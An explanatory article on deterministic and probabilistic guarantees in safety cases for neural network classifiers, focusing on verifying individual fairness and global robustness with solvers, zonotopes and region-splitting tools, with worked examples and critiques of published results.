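# Deterministic and Probabilistic Guarantees Against Misclassification in Safety Arguments

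## What the two kinds of guarantee claim

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "clear" or "refer" for a chest X-ray. If a misclassification can cause harm, whoever deploys the classifier may have to show beforehand that such errors will not occur or will be rare. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A probabilistic guarantee is a bound on how often the property fails, or on the chance that a verdict about it is wrong. Researchers use the word "verified" for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

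### Classifiers and safety cases

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, so nobody can tell from the design what the network will do with an input outside that collection.

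The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If a loan network gives "approve" a score of 3 and "refuse" a score of 1, the softmax outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the network's answer is "approve", the class with the highest output. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) call the highest output the network's confidence. "Model confidence" is less ambiguous, since statisticians and safety assessors use "confidence" in other senses. The softmax calculation does not ensure that this number is the probability that the answer is right, and a separate field of research deals with miscalibration, the gap between a network's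 confidence and its accuracy.

Guarantees of either kind usually reach a decision-maker as part of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* page, using a definition from a defence standard, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to fields as different as healthcare and high-rise buildings.

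*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a lender's classifier gives the same answer to men and women whose applications are otherwise identical. Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact, such as a log of test results, and an argument is the reasoning from that fact to the claim. A safety case also includes assumptions, which *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes as claims that the writer takes as true without further backing. A lender might assume that every applicant is between 18 and 100 years old, because its proof covers only that range. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that uses ethical principles, including fairness, as the top-level claim, though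 fairness is not the most familiar subject for a safety case.

### A rule to check against

Proving that a classifier never gives a wrong answer would require the right answer for every possible input, and usually nobody has it. The right answer for a loan applicant is presumably whether she would repay, and a lender never finds this out about the people it refuses. The German Credit dataset, a standard one in this research, contains 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, which covers a tiny part of the combinations of age, income and history that an application form allows. Lee and colleagues write that evaluators of AI systems in general often have no stable ground truth, so they use proxies or compare the system with whatever person or system did the job before.

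A proof therefore needs a requirement that one can check from the network's inputs and outputs alone. An output class is then a misclassification if it breaks the chosen requirement.

Individual fairness is a rule of this kind: similar people must get the same class. In its exact form, "similar" means that two people differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. Write an input as (*a*, *s*), where *s* is the protected attribute and *a* stands for all the others, and write *f*(*a*, *s*) for the class that the network gives it. The network is individually fair if

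for all *a*, *s* and *s*′: *f*(*a*, *s*) = *f*(*a*, *s*′).

A violation of individual fairness always involves two similar inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. Such a pair is a counterexample to the claim that the network is fair. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) call it an unfairness witness in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the rule with a toy hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, so there are 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. A woman and a man with the top score and five years of experience both get a positive answer, and a pair with the lowest score and five years both get a negative one, so both pairs satisfy the rule. With the lowest score and three years, the woman gets a positive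 answer and the man a negative one, which violates the rule. One could check all 30 pairs, but a realistic application form may have an extremely large or infinite number of them.

A proof of individual fairness shows that decisions are consistent, not that they are correct. A lender can refuse two applicants who would both have repaid and still satisfy the rule. As a step in a proof, *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes a network with every weight set to zero, which gives the same output for every input and is therefore perfectly fair but useless. If a lender does violate the rule for a pair of applicants, the violation doesn't show which one got the wrong decision. To claim that its decisions are good, a lender needs separate evidence of accuracy.

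The exact form also misses some kinds of discrimination. It holds every other attribute fixed, so a network can satisfy it while relying on, for example, gaps in employment that are more common among women. Group fairness, which compares the treatment of whole groups, could detect this, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can mask disparities between individuals.

### Near-identical people, and one person or everyone

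Applicants who are identical in all but sex are rare in practice, and it seems natural to ask for the same answer when they are nearly identical. The tolerance form does this. It lets the other attributes differ by up to a small amount ε:

for all *a*, *a*′ and all *s* ≠ *s*′: if ‖*a* − *a*′‖ ≤ ε, then *f*(*a*, *s*) = *f*(*a*′, *s*′).

Here ‖*a* − *a*′‖ is a distance between the two sets of attributes. In one version, Athavale and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each attribute and require categorical attributes, such as type of housing, to match exactly.

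Adding a tolerance to the exact form makes the requirement much harder to satisfy. A classifier that approves everyone with an income of £30,000 or more, and refuses everyone else, satisfies the exact form because sex makes no difference to its answer. With an income tolerance of £500, however, a woman with £29,900 who is refused and a man with £30,100 who is approved form a violating pair, although sex still plays no part. Such pairs exist wherever a boundary between classes runs through a continuous attribute. Athavale and colleagues conclude that only a degenerate network, one that gives every input the same class, could satisfy such a strict requirement. They therefore count a pair only if the model's confidence for at least one member exceeds a threshold κ, on the view that a sensible network should produce low confidence near a boundary.

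The size of ε also affects measured results. In *NNV3*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) checked a small network that predicts income from US census data. They certified fair treatment for 89% of the people they tried when ε = 0 and for 22% when ε = 0.1. They call the ε = 0 version "counterfactual fairness" and use "individual fairness" only for ε above zero. A fairness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which version it refers to.

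Guarantees also differ in whose treatment they cover. A local property concerns the surroundings of one given input, such as an applicant, her counterpart of the other sex, and perhaps a small region around them. A global property concerns every input in the domain. Zhang and Sun note that global fairness implies local fairness, but not necessarily the reverse, and that the global property is harder to verify. A lender who has checked local fairness for each of last year's applicants therefore has no guarantee about next year's applicants.

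### Every input, or inputs from a distribution

Let *X* be a set of inputs, *D* a probability distribution over inputs, and *p* a small number. For individual fairness an "input" *x* is a pair of similar people. The two guarantees are then:

| Deterministic guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|
| For all *x* in *X*, the property holds. | For *x* drawn from *D*, the probability that the property fails is at most *p*. |

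The deterministic claim contains no distribution, so a single counterexample anywhere in *X* refutes it, even if that kind of applicant never appears. The probabilistic claim can be true despite any number of counterexamples, provided their total probability under *D* is small enough. If the lender opens branches in a poorer region, *D* changes and the probabilistic bound may no longer hold, even though the network has not changed. The deterministic proof still covers new applicants within *X*, but it establishes nothing about those outside *X*.

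A deterministic guarantee implies a probabilistic one with *p* = 0 for every distribution confined to *X*, but the converse does not hold. Even if the violation rate is exactly zero, there may be violating pairs that have zero probability under *D*, and in practice a bound obtained from samples is above zero.

Some guarantees fall between the two kinds. In research on robustness, where the property is that small changes to an input leave its class unchanged, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) contrasts the classical certificate, a worst-case guarantee for each certified input, with relaxed versions that hold only across a distribution. A proof attempt that runs out of time provides neither kind of guarantee, however long it ran, so Huang and colleagues seem right to report such runs as inconclusive.

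### A thousand pairs of applicants

Suppose a lender's classifier faces exactly 1,000 pairs of applicants, where the members of each pair differ only in sex, and it gives the two members different classes in 2 of the pairs. The deterministic claim "for all pairs, both members get the same class" is then false, even though 998 pairs satisfy it. If every pair is equally likely to come up, the probability of a violation is 0.2%, so the probabilistic claim "the probability of a violation is at most 1%" is true.

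Suppose a tester who knows none of this picks 100 different pairs at random. The chance that the sample leaves out the first violating pair is 900/1,000, and the chance that it then leaves out the other is 899/999, so the tester has about an 81% chance of finding no violation. The sample would have to grow to 777 pairs to bring that chance below 5%, and only a check of all 1,000 could establish that a classifier had no violating pair.

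The 0.2% also depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally likely. If the two violating pairs represented common types of applicant who made up 5% of the lender's business, the violation rate would be 5%, and the universal claim would still be false.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution violates the property. It depends on both the classifier and the distribution. In the example it is 0.2%, but outside toy examples nobody knows the exact rate.

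If 100 random pairs contain no violation, a standard calculation gives an upper bound of about 3% on the violation rate, at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound, not the share of applicants who get consistent treatment. If many testers each drew a fresh sample and used the same method, at least 95% of them would get a true bound.

In some results the two figures are equal. Tumlin and colleagues tested an object-detection network that was too large to analyze exhaustively. They used a random calibration sample to construct a set meant to contain the network's outputs. With at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of that sample, the output for a new input falls inside the set with a probability of at least 99.9%. The confidence level allows for an unlucky sample, and the probability allows for an unusual input. They needed 9,230 calibration inputs for each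 property to reach both levels.

An assessor's belief that a proof applies is separate from the guarantee itself. Suppose the lender retrains the classifier and a verification program reports that all 1,000 pairs now get consistent answers. If the report is correct and concerns the network in use, the violation rate is zero for any distribution over those pairs. An assessor has to judge whether both conditions hold, and can express that judgement as a probability.

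Work on conventional software has gone furthest with this idea. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, and hold that one can never be certain of this but can assign it a probability. For Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, that probability is a bridge between correctness, the aim of verification, and reliability, the aim of assurance for a whole system. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the arithmetic. Software without faults does not fail, so

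P(failure on a random demand) = P(failure, if faulty) × P(faulty).

An assessor who is 99% sure that a program has no faults, and who thinks a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, puts the probability of failure per demand at 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The 99% is the assessor's probability that the program will never fail, however many demands it receives, and not a success rate. For a trained network, the claim of perfection would have to cover something narrower than the whole program, such as the absence of violating pairs within a stated set.

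Finally, model confidence is the softmax output described earlier, a number the network produces for each input. It doesn't measure how often the network breaks a rule or how sure an assessor may be. Athavale and colleagues trained a small network on data from COMPAS, a commercial system for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and looked for pairs of defendants who differed in ethnicity. They found a violating pair with a model confidence of 0.969.

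The property to be proved can still include model confidence, as it does with the threshold κ used by Athavale and colleagues, but it needs to be chosen carefully. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) argues that their condition is too strict for robustness and proposes a weaker one, under which two classes must agree only when the confidence is high for both inputs. Applied to loans, the weaker condition would allow a classifier to approve a man with a confidence of 0.95 and refuse his female counterpart with 0.55. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that even the stricter condition is satisfied by any network whose confidence never rises above κ, whatever answers it gives.

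## Proving that no similar pair is classified differently

If income can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many pairs of applicants, so a proof has to cover them all without checking each one. The usual method is to write equations and inequalities that only a similar pair that is classified differently could satisfy, then use a program called a solver to check whether they have a solution.

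### Two copies of one network

Most solvers for neural networks check statements about a single input, for example that a score stays below 10 whenever the input lies in a given range. Individual fairness involves comparing two runs of the network, which makes it a 2-safety property. The standard way to check such a property is self-composition, which joins two copies of a program into one larger program.

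*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) applied this idea to fairness. Its "product network" takes both applicants' data as one long input. Each layer contains the original weights twice, and the weights between the two copies are zero, so neither applicant's data can affect the other's result. A final step subtracts one class (0 or 1) from the other and takes the absolute value, so the product network outputs 1 exactly when the classes differ. The absolute value of *a* equals ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(−*a*), so an existing solver can handle this step too.

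The check then goes as follows:

1. Write every neuron in both copies as an equation.
2. Add constraints that make the two inputs similar. The protected attribute differs, the other attributes are equal or within ε of each other, and all of them lie within stated ranges.
3. Add the constraint that the two classes differ.
4. Run the solver to see whether any values satisfy all of this at once.

If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns the values of a violating pair. If it returns "unsatisfiable", there is a deterministic guarantee that no violating pair exists within the stated ranges.

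Suppose a lender's network has a single hidden neuron. With income *i* in thousands of pounds, the neuron outputs ReLU(*i* − 50) for a woman and ReLU(*i* − 40) for a man, and the network approves anyone for whom this output exceeds 20. The solver looks for an income at which the network refuses the woman and approves the man:

ReLU(*i* − 50) ≤ 20 and ReLU(*i* − 40) > 20.

ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so the solver can treat the two sides as separate cases. If both neurons are on, which requires an income above 50, the conditions become *i* ≤ 70 and *i* > 60. An income of £65,000 satisfies them, so the solver reports "satisfiable" and returns a woman and a man who both earn that amount. The opposite case, in which the network approves the woman and refuses the man, needs an income both above 70 and at most 60, so it has no solution.

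If the lender serves only people who earn up to £50,000 and adds this as a constraint, the neuron's output for a man is at most 10. The network then refuses everyone in the range, and the solver reports "unsatisfiable". The weights still favour men, so the proof holds only for incomes up to £50,000.

### Why the search is hard

Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and two copies of the network have up to 2²ⁿ. For two copies of a network with 50 ReLU neurons, that is about 10³⁰. A solver can check any one combination quickly because the constraints are all linear, but it can't check that many. Khedr and Shoukry note that the search for a violating pair is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every network as networks grow.

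Many combinations can't occur. In the example, the woman's neuron is never on while the man's is off. A solver can also calculate bounds on each neuron's input before it starts, and a neuron whose input is always positive or always negative needs no split. For example, if no income exceeds £50,000, the woman's neuron is always off, so it needs no split.

For the remaining neurons, solvers save time by over-approximation. If the input ŷ of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the solver replaces the neuron's exact output *y* with a triangle of permitted values:

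*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ ŷ, and *y* ≤ *u*(ŷ − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, for example, the real neuron outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the triangle permits any output from 0 to 0.5. This looser version allows everything the real network can do, so if it contains no violating pair, neither does the real network, and the solver has a proof without splitting the neuron.

A solution of the looser problem may be a spurious counterexample, one that relies on values the real neurons never produce. The solver can then split a neuron into its two cases and try again, or stop and report "unknown".

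A verifier is sound if it reports "holds" only when the property holds in the model it analyses. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A verifier that over-approximates and never splits can be sound and fast, but not complete. Khedr and Shoukry use a solver called PeregriNN, which keeps refining its triangles and is both sound and complete for ReLU networks.

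### Why a global rule needs a threshold

A tolerance above zero creates violating pairs at every boundary that runs through a continuous attribute, as the example with an income tolerance of £500 showed. Global robustness, the rule that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, fails in the same way. If we turn an approved applicant into a refused one by changing only continuous attributes, in steps smaller than ε, the class must change at some step. The applicants just before and after that step violate the rule. The same argument works for the tolerance form of individual fairness if the applicant's sex also switches at every step.

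The argument doesn't affect the exact form of fairness, where the members of a pair differ only in the protected attribute, so there are no small steps to take.

Athavale and colleagues avoid this with their threshold κ on model confidence. In symbols, their condition is:

for all *x*, *x*′: if *x* and *x*′ are similar and conf(*x*) > κ, then class(*x*) = class(*x*′).

"Similar" can stand for the robustness condition or the fairness condition, so one definition covers both.

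With two classes, a confidence above κ means that the winning score leads the other by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 1.10 for κ = 0.75. The network satisfies the condition if its lead can't fall from 1.10 to zero within a distance of ε, so a network whose scores change gradually can satisfy it. But the confidence of a two-class network is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only ties, and the step-by-step argument applies again.

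### Bounds on the softmax

To use this condition, a solver has to handle the softmax, which contains exponentials. Marabou, the solver that Athavale and colleagues use, is sound and complete for networks made of straight-line pieces, but it can't represent an exponential. They therefore replace the softmax with a simpler approximation and calculate how large the error can be.

Let *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ be the scores for *n* classes, let *i* be the winning class, and let *M* be the highest score among the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by *e* to the power of *z*ᵢ gives

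softmaxᵢ = 1 / (1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ − *z*ᵢ) over all *j* ≠ *i*.

The sum *S* has *n* − 1 positive terms, and the largest of them is exp(*M* − *z*ᵢ). It therefore lies between exp(*M* − *z*ᵢ) and (*n* − 1) exp(*M* − *z*ᵢ). With the sigmoid function Sig(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)), this becomes

Sig(*z*ᵢ − *M* − ln(*n* − 1)) ≤ softmaxᵢ ≤ Sig(*z*ᵢ − *M*).

The published paper has a plus sign before ln(*n* − 1) in the lower bound. This can't be right, because three equal scores give a softmax output of 1/3, while the printed bound would be 2/3. The error calculation in the paper's appendix agrees with a minus sign, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

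The bounds coincide for two classes because ln(*n* − 1) is zero. For more classes, they differ by 1/(1 + α) − 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)α), where α is exp(*M* − *z*ᵢ). This gap is widest when α = 1/√(*n* − 1), where it equals (*n* − 2)/(√(*n* − 1) + 1)². The maximum gap is about 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten, which is why the method suits networks with few classes.

The sigmoid is still a curve, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with 35 straight segments that stay within δ = 0.005 of it. The total error is then at most

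*b* = (*n* − 2)/(√(*n* − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

The approximate confidence is never more than *b* below the real one, so any input with a real confidence above κ has an approximate confidence above κ − *b*, and a query at κ − *b* covers it. Based on this idea, the soundness theorem states that if the approximate network satisfies the condition at κ − *b*, the real network satisfies it at κ. The theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above 1/2, because otherwise the two versions of the network might assign different classes.

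Under the theorem, a solver's answer at a given threshold certifies the real network only at a threshold higher by *b*. With δ = 0.005, *b* is 0.01 for two classes and about 0.18 for three.

### Results for credit and reoffending

Athavale and colleagues trained networks of up to 50 neurons on public datasets and checked two of them for global fairness.

| Network | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Solver's answer | Time |
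|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Unsatisfiable | 10.2 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Unsatisfiable | 11.5 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Satisfiable | 7.4 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Satisfiable | 18.3 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Satisfiable | 25.8 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Unsatisfiable | 171 min 15 s |

The paper states that the approximation causes no error for two-class networks such as the German Credit network, but its theorem leaves an error of 2δ = 0.01, so a query at 0.5 certifies the network only for confidences above 0.51. This hardly weakens the result, because only applicants very close to the boundary have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.51. The results table doesn't list the tolerance ε, but given the step-by-step argument above, the proof presumably concerns applicants who match, or very nearly match, on their other attributes.

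The network's usefulness is less clear. It classified 71% of people correctly, while Zhang and Sun report an accuracy of about 75.6% on the same dataset for an untrained network with tiny random weights. The two papers may have used different test data, but a credit network that does no better than an untrained one may give most applicants the same answer, which would make it easy to prove fair.

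The violating pairs for COMPAS are solid evidence because anyone can run the network on the two defendants and see that it puts them in different classes. Athavale and colleagues did this for the pair described earlier, with a confidence of 0.969. They found violating pairs for gender at every threshold they tried.

The proof at 0.999 is more doubtful because the paper doesn't make clear which threshold the solver received. The COMPAS network has three classes, so *b* is about 0.18. If the solver received 0.999, the theorem certifies the network only for confidences above 1.18, which is impossible because confidence cannot exceed 1. The paper's discussion suggests that the solver may instead have received 0.828, which is 0.999 minus an error of 0.171. But 0.171 leaves out the 2δ from the straight segments. With that added, the theorem certifies the network only for confidences above about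 1.01, which is also impossible.

Athavale and colleagues conclude that the network is certainly fair above 0.999. On either reading, their theorem doesn't support this at δ = 0.005. The conclusion could still be true, since *b* is a worst case and the gap between the softmax bounds shrinks as the confidence approaches 1. A finer approximation might also support it. With δ = 0.0001, the value used in a worked example in the appendix, a query at 0.828 would certify confidences above about 0.9998. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to pairs in which the network is almost completely confident about at least one defendant.

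In the same paper's global robustness tests on German Credit, the solver found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75, even for large distances between inputs. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. For the COMPAS, law school and census income networks, Athavale and colleagues report proofs for all confidence values above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

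The law school and income networks have two classes, so the condition approaches the unrestricted rule as the threshold approaches 0.5. A network can satisfy that rule only by ignoring its continuous inputs. These networks may give nearly everyone the same answer. The income network's accuracy was 77%, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network that Zhang and Sun tested on census data.

### Larger networks and a weaker condition

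The solver's speed is a more general obstacle. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, by largely the same group of researchers, reports that the largest network in the 2024 experiments had 15 ReLU neurons. It introduces a tool called TwoSafe that handles networks with several hundred.

TwoSafe represents a set of points as a zonotope, which is described by a centre and a list of directions in which one can move away from the centre, up to a fixed distance each way. The tool sends the whole set through the network at once. Multiplying by weights and adding turns one zonotope into another without any error. If a ReLU neuron could be either on or off, the tool adds a direction to the zonotope to cover the approximation error.

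These errors distort comparisons between two runs. The paper's example is a network that outputs ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The true output lies between 0 and 2, but the zonotope gives a range from 0 to 3. Two copies of this network that receive the same input always produce equal outputs. However, subtracting one copy's zonotope from the other's doesn't cancel the separate ReLU errors, so the outputs seem to differ by as much as 1. A differential zonotope tracks the difference itself through the layers, alongside the two runs, and in this example gives a difference of exactly zero.

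In a robustness check, the two inputs are close but not equal. TwoSafe gives them a large shared component and a small separate component each. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the pair is

*x* = 0.5 + 0.45*s* + 0.05*u* and *y* = 0.5 + 0.45*s* + 0.05*v*,

where *s*, *u* and *v* range from −1 to 1. The two inputs can never be more than 0.1 apart, and every pair in the range that is within 0.1 of each other can take this form.

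Confidence is also simpler to handle than before. Since the softmax output is at most Sig(*z*ᵢ − *M*), a confidence above κ requires a lead of more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)) over the next class. This condition is linear, so the tool doesn't need straight segments or an allowance for δ. For every pair of different classes, it checks whether the final zonotopes contain outputs with the required leads. If they don't, that part of the domain is safe. If the tool finds a candidate, it runs the network on it to check whether the violation is real. If neither step gives an answer, the tool splits the zonotope in two and checks both halves. It reports "unknown" if time runs out.

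TwoSafe can check the original condition or the weaker, symmetric one, under which two similar inputs must get the same class only if the confidence is high for both. Take a network with a single input *x*, whose scores for its two classes are *x* and 0, and let κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The confidence reaches 0.75 when *x* is at least about 1.10 or at most about −1.10. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the original condition because they are 1.5 apart, belong to different classes, and the confidence at 1.1 is high. They don't violate the symmetric condition, because the confidence at −0.4 is low. The network satisfies the symmetric condition because any two high-confidence inputs in different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, which is more than ε.

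The experiments covered four networks. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe found a proof with ε = 0.001, and the time it took. The lowest threshold tried was 0.6, and the time limit was two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Original condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (passing the bar exam) | 4 | 7 | 0.6, in 1.3 s | 0.6, in 2.0 s |
| LHC (classifying particles at CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.9, in 0.7 s | 0.8, in 58 s |
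| ACAS Xu (avoiding aircraft collisions) | 5 | 300 | 0.7, in 6,742 s | 0.6, in 6,914 s |
| HAR (recognizing physical activity from sensors) | 561 | 500 | 0.6, in 1.4 s | 0.6, in 11 s |

Verification time depends on more than network size. HAR is the largest network here but took seconds, perhaps because its training included a penalty on large weights that makes verification easier. ACAS Xu, which has six hidden layers, took nearly two hours at low thresholds. A higher threshold leaves fewer inputs to cover, and at 0.99 the same network took about three minutes. The tolerance also matters. With ε = 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the original condition for HAR only at a threshold of 0.99, and it found a real violation of the symmetric condition at 0.6.

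The older method proved the Law cases in about two seconds but ran out of memory on every HAR case. On LHC and ACAS Xu, it either ran out of time or reported counterexamples. Where TwoSafe found a proof but the older method reported a counterexample, manual inspection showed that the counterexample was spurious. *Differential Zonotopes* attributes this to the coarse softmax approximation and reports an error of up to 0.40 for five classes, although the formula above gives 0.34. The older method's proofs are still sound, because an over-approximation can produce spurious violations but can't miss real ones. However, one should run the real network on any pair that such a tool returns.

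The ACAS Xu proof covers only a small box of inputs. On a scale from −1 to 1, three of the five inputs vary by just 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05, so most situations that an aircraft could meet lie outside the box. The researchers also found no input in the box for which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. If none exists, the condition holds trivially and the proof gives no information about how the network behaves. The researchers did find such inputs for the other three networks.

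All of these results concern robustness, not fairness. The Law network makes predictions about people, but its experiment compared slightly different inputs. A fairness check would have to give the two copies different values of a protected attribute, and the paper reports no such experiment.

### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

A developer can also try to make the property true from the start, most simply by leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. If the network never receives an applicant's sex, two applicants who differ only in sex give it identical inputs, so the exact form of individual fairness holds for everyone. This guarantee is global and deterministic, and it needs no solver. However, Khedr and Shoukry point out that discrimination can continue through other attributes.

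For networks that do receive the attribute, Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty for unfairness to the usual training objective. They compare a local and a global version. The local penalty measures, for each person in the training data, how badly the network could do on anyone similar to that person. The global penalty uses the product network to calculate an upper bound on how far apart two outputs can be anywhere in the domain.

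Training with either penalty does not by itself prove that a network is fair. Khedr and Shoukry show that a network is fair if the global bound reaches zero by the end of training. But the bound covers all pairs of inputs, including pairs of dissimilar people, so it can reach zero only if the network gives everybody the same output. For any useful network, the guarantee has to come from running the verifier after training.

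They did this for every combination of categorical attributes, such as a particular sex, race and type of job, and counted the combinations in which the verifier found no violating pair. The results below are for the exact form of fairness. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the share of combinations certified.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Local penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
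| Census income | 84.6%, 1.8% | 83.3%, 95.3% | 82.3%, 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3%, 14.8% | 69.7%, 82.7% | 72.7%, 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3%, 47.2% | 63.8%, 100% | 65.1%, 100% |
| Law school | 87.6%, 34.2% | 86.7%, 86.5% | 84.9%, 70.1% |

Only the two COMPAS networks with a certified share of 100% have a global guarantee for their whole domain. In the other cases, the guarantee covers only some combinations of attributes. The improvement is still large, and accuracy fell by less than six percentage points in every case. A heavier penalty reduces accuracy more. In a separate test on German Credit, with a tolerance for numerical attributes, Khedr and Shoukry raised the certified share from 95% to 100% by making the penalty five times as heavy, and accuracy dropped from 73% to 66%.

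They also measured how misleading a local check can be. For a census income network with a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier certified local fairness for 99.95% of the individuals it checked, but certified fairness in only 66% of the combinations of categorical attributes. With a tolerance of 0.02, the figures were 89% and 7%. Most of the violating pairs were presumably in parts of the domain far from anyone in the data.

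When the similarity rule has a tolerance, even a certified share of 100% can be a bad sign. Khedr and Shoukry reached 100% on census income with an accuracy of 82.3%. But their rule has no confidence threshold, so the step-by-step argument applies within each combination of categorical attributes. A network that passes must give the same answer to everyone in a combination, whatever their age or working hours. Athavale and colleagues make the same criticism, that a network can pass only if its class changes with categorical attributes alone.

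Zhang and Sun try to avoid verifying the trained network altogether. They begin with a network that has very small random weights and prove that it is fair, using an existing verifier called Fairify. For census income this took 38 minutes. They then train the network in a way that is meant to preserve fairness. During training, the algorithm keeps each person's recorded value of the protected attribute with a certain probability and otherwise swaps it for a different one. For an attribute with *k* values, the probability of keeping it is

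*p* = *e*^γ / (*e*^γ + *k* − 1).

For example, with two values and γ = 0, *p* is 1/2 and the recorded sex is completely random. The method chooses γ so that the protected attribute's effects on certain weights cancel out on average.

Zhang and Sun claim a global guarantee for the finished network, but their theorem states only that a fair network "is expected to be individually fair" after one update. The argument approximates the network as linear over a small step and uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that an actual update differs from the average by more than a given amount. Larger samples reduce this probability, but not to zero.

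An average can't prove a rule about every pair. Suppose that after training, an applicant's sex changes the score by 0.001 near the boundary between approval and refusal. The decision then depends on sex for some possible applicants whose scores are within 0.001 of that boundary. The untrained network may have passed the check only because it gave everyone the same class and so had no boundary inside the domain. Training has to create a boundary for the network to be useful.

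The test results are nevertheless very good. Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of each person in the test data, and the class never changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. On the law school data, a network with ordinary training gave consistent answers for only 26% of people, and an earlier method with a purely local guarantee did so for 51%. Accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary training, except on COMPAS, where it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. The consistency results are good evidence about people who resemble those in the test data, but they aren't a global guarantee.

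A verifier could in principle prove whether the finished networks ever classify a similar pair differently, but Zhang and Sun report such proofs only for the untrained ones. They also illustrate the difficulty with a more accurate census income network from earlier research, on which Fairify spent 178 minutes checking 21 of the 16,000 parts into which it had divided the domain. It found violating pairs in 15 of them and was inconclusive on the other 6.

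## Proving what share of cases is treated consistently

A single violating pair refutes the claim that a network treats all cases consistently, and trained networks usually have at least one. Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks for individual fairness and found a violating pair in every one. A lender that learns its network has such a pair still doesn't know whether the network treats one pair in a billion inconsistently or one in three.

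A proof can also establish a minimum rate of consistent treatment. A verifier divides the input domain into regions, tries to prove fairness for each one, and adds up the sizes of the regions where the proof succeeds. This total, as a fraction of the domain, is the certified share. If the certified share is 80%, at most 20% of the pairs in the domain violate fairness. The guarantee is probabilistic, since it allows some violations, but it needs no statistical confidence level because it doesn't rely on sampling.

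### How FairQuant divides the domain

FairQuant, the tool that Kim and colleagues built, starts with the whole domain as one region and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate a range that contains the network's score for everyone in the region with one value of the protected attribute, and a second range for the same people with the other value.
2. Compare the two ranges with zero, the boundary between the classes. If both lie above zero, or both lie below, every pair gets the same class and the region is fair. If one lies above and the other below, every pair is a violating pair and the region is unfair. In all other cases the region is undecided.
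3. Split each undecided region in two and return to step 1.

The fair regions make up the certified share, and the unfair regions make up the falsified share. The true violation rate is at least the falsified share and at most the sum of the falsified and undecided shares.

The ranges are "symbolic", which means that FairQuant keeps them as formulas in the inputs for as long as it can. The toy hiring network shows why this helps. Let *x* be the interview score, from 1 to 5, and *t* the years of experience, from 0 to 5. For a woman, the two hidden neurons receive

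2*x* + 1.2*t* and −0.2*x* + 0.4*t*.

The final score is 0.2 times the first neuron's output minus the second neuron's output, and a score above zero means a positive answer. The first neuron's input lies between 2 and 16, so this neuron is always on. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1.8, so FairQuant has to over-approximate its output with straight lines.

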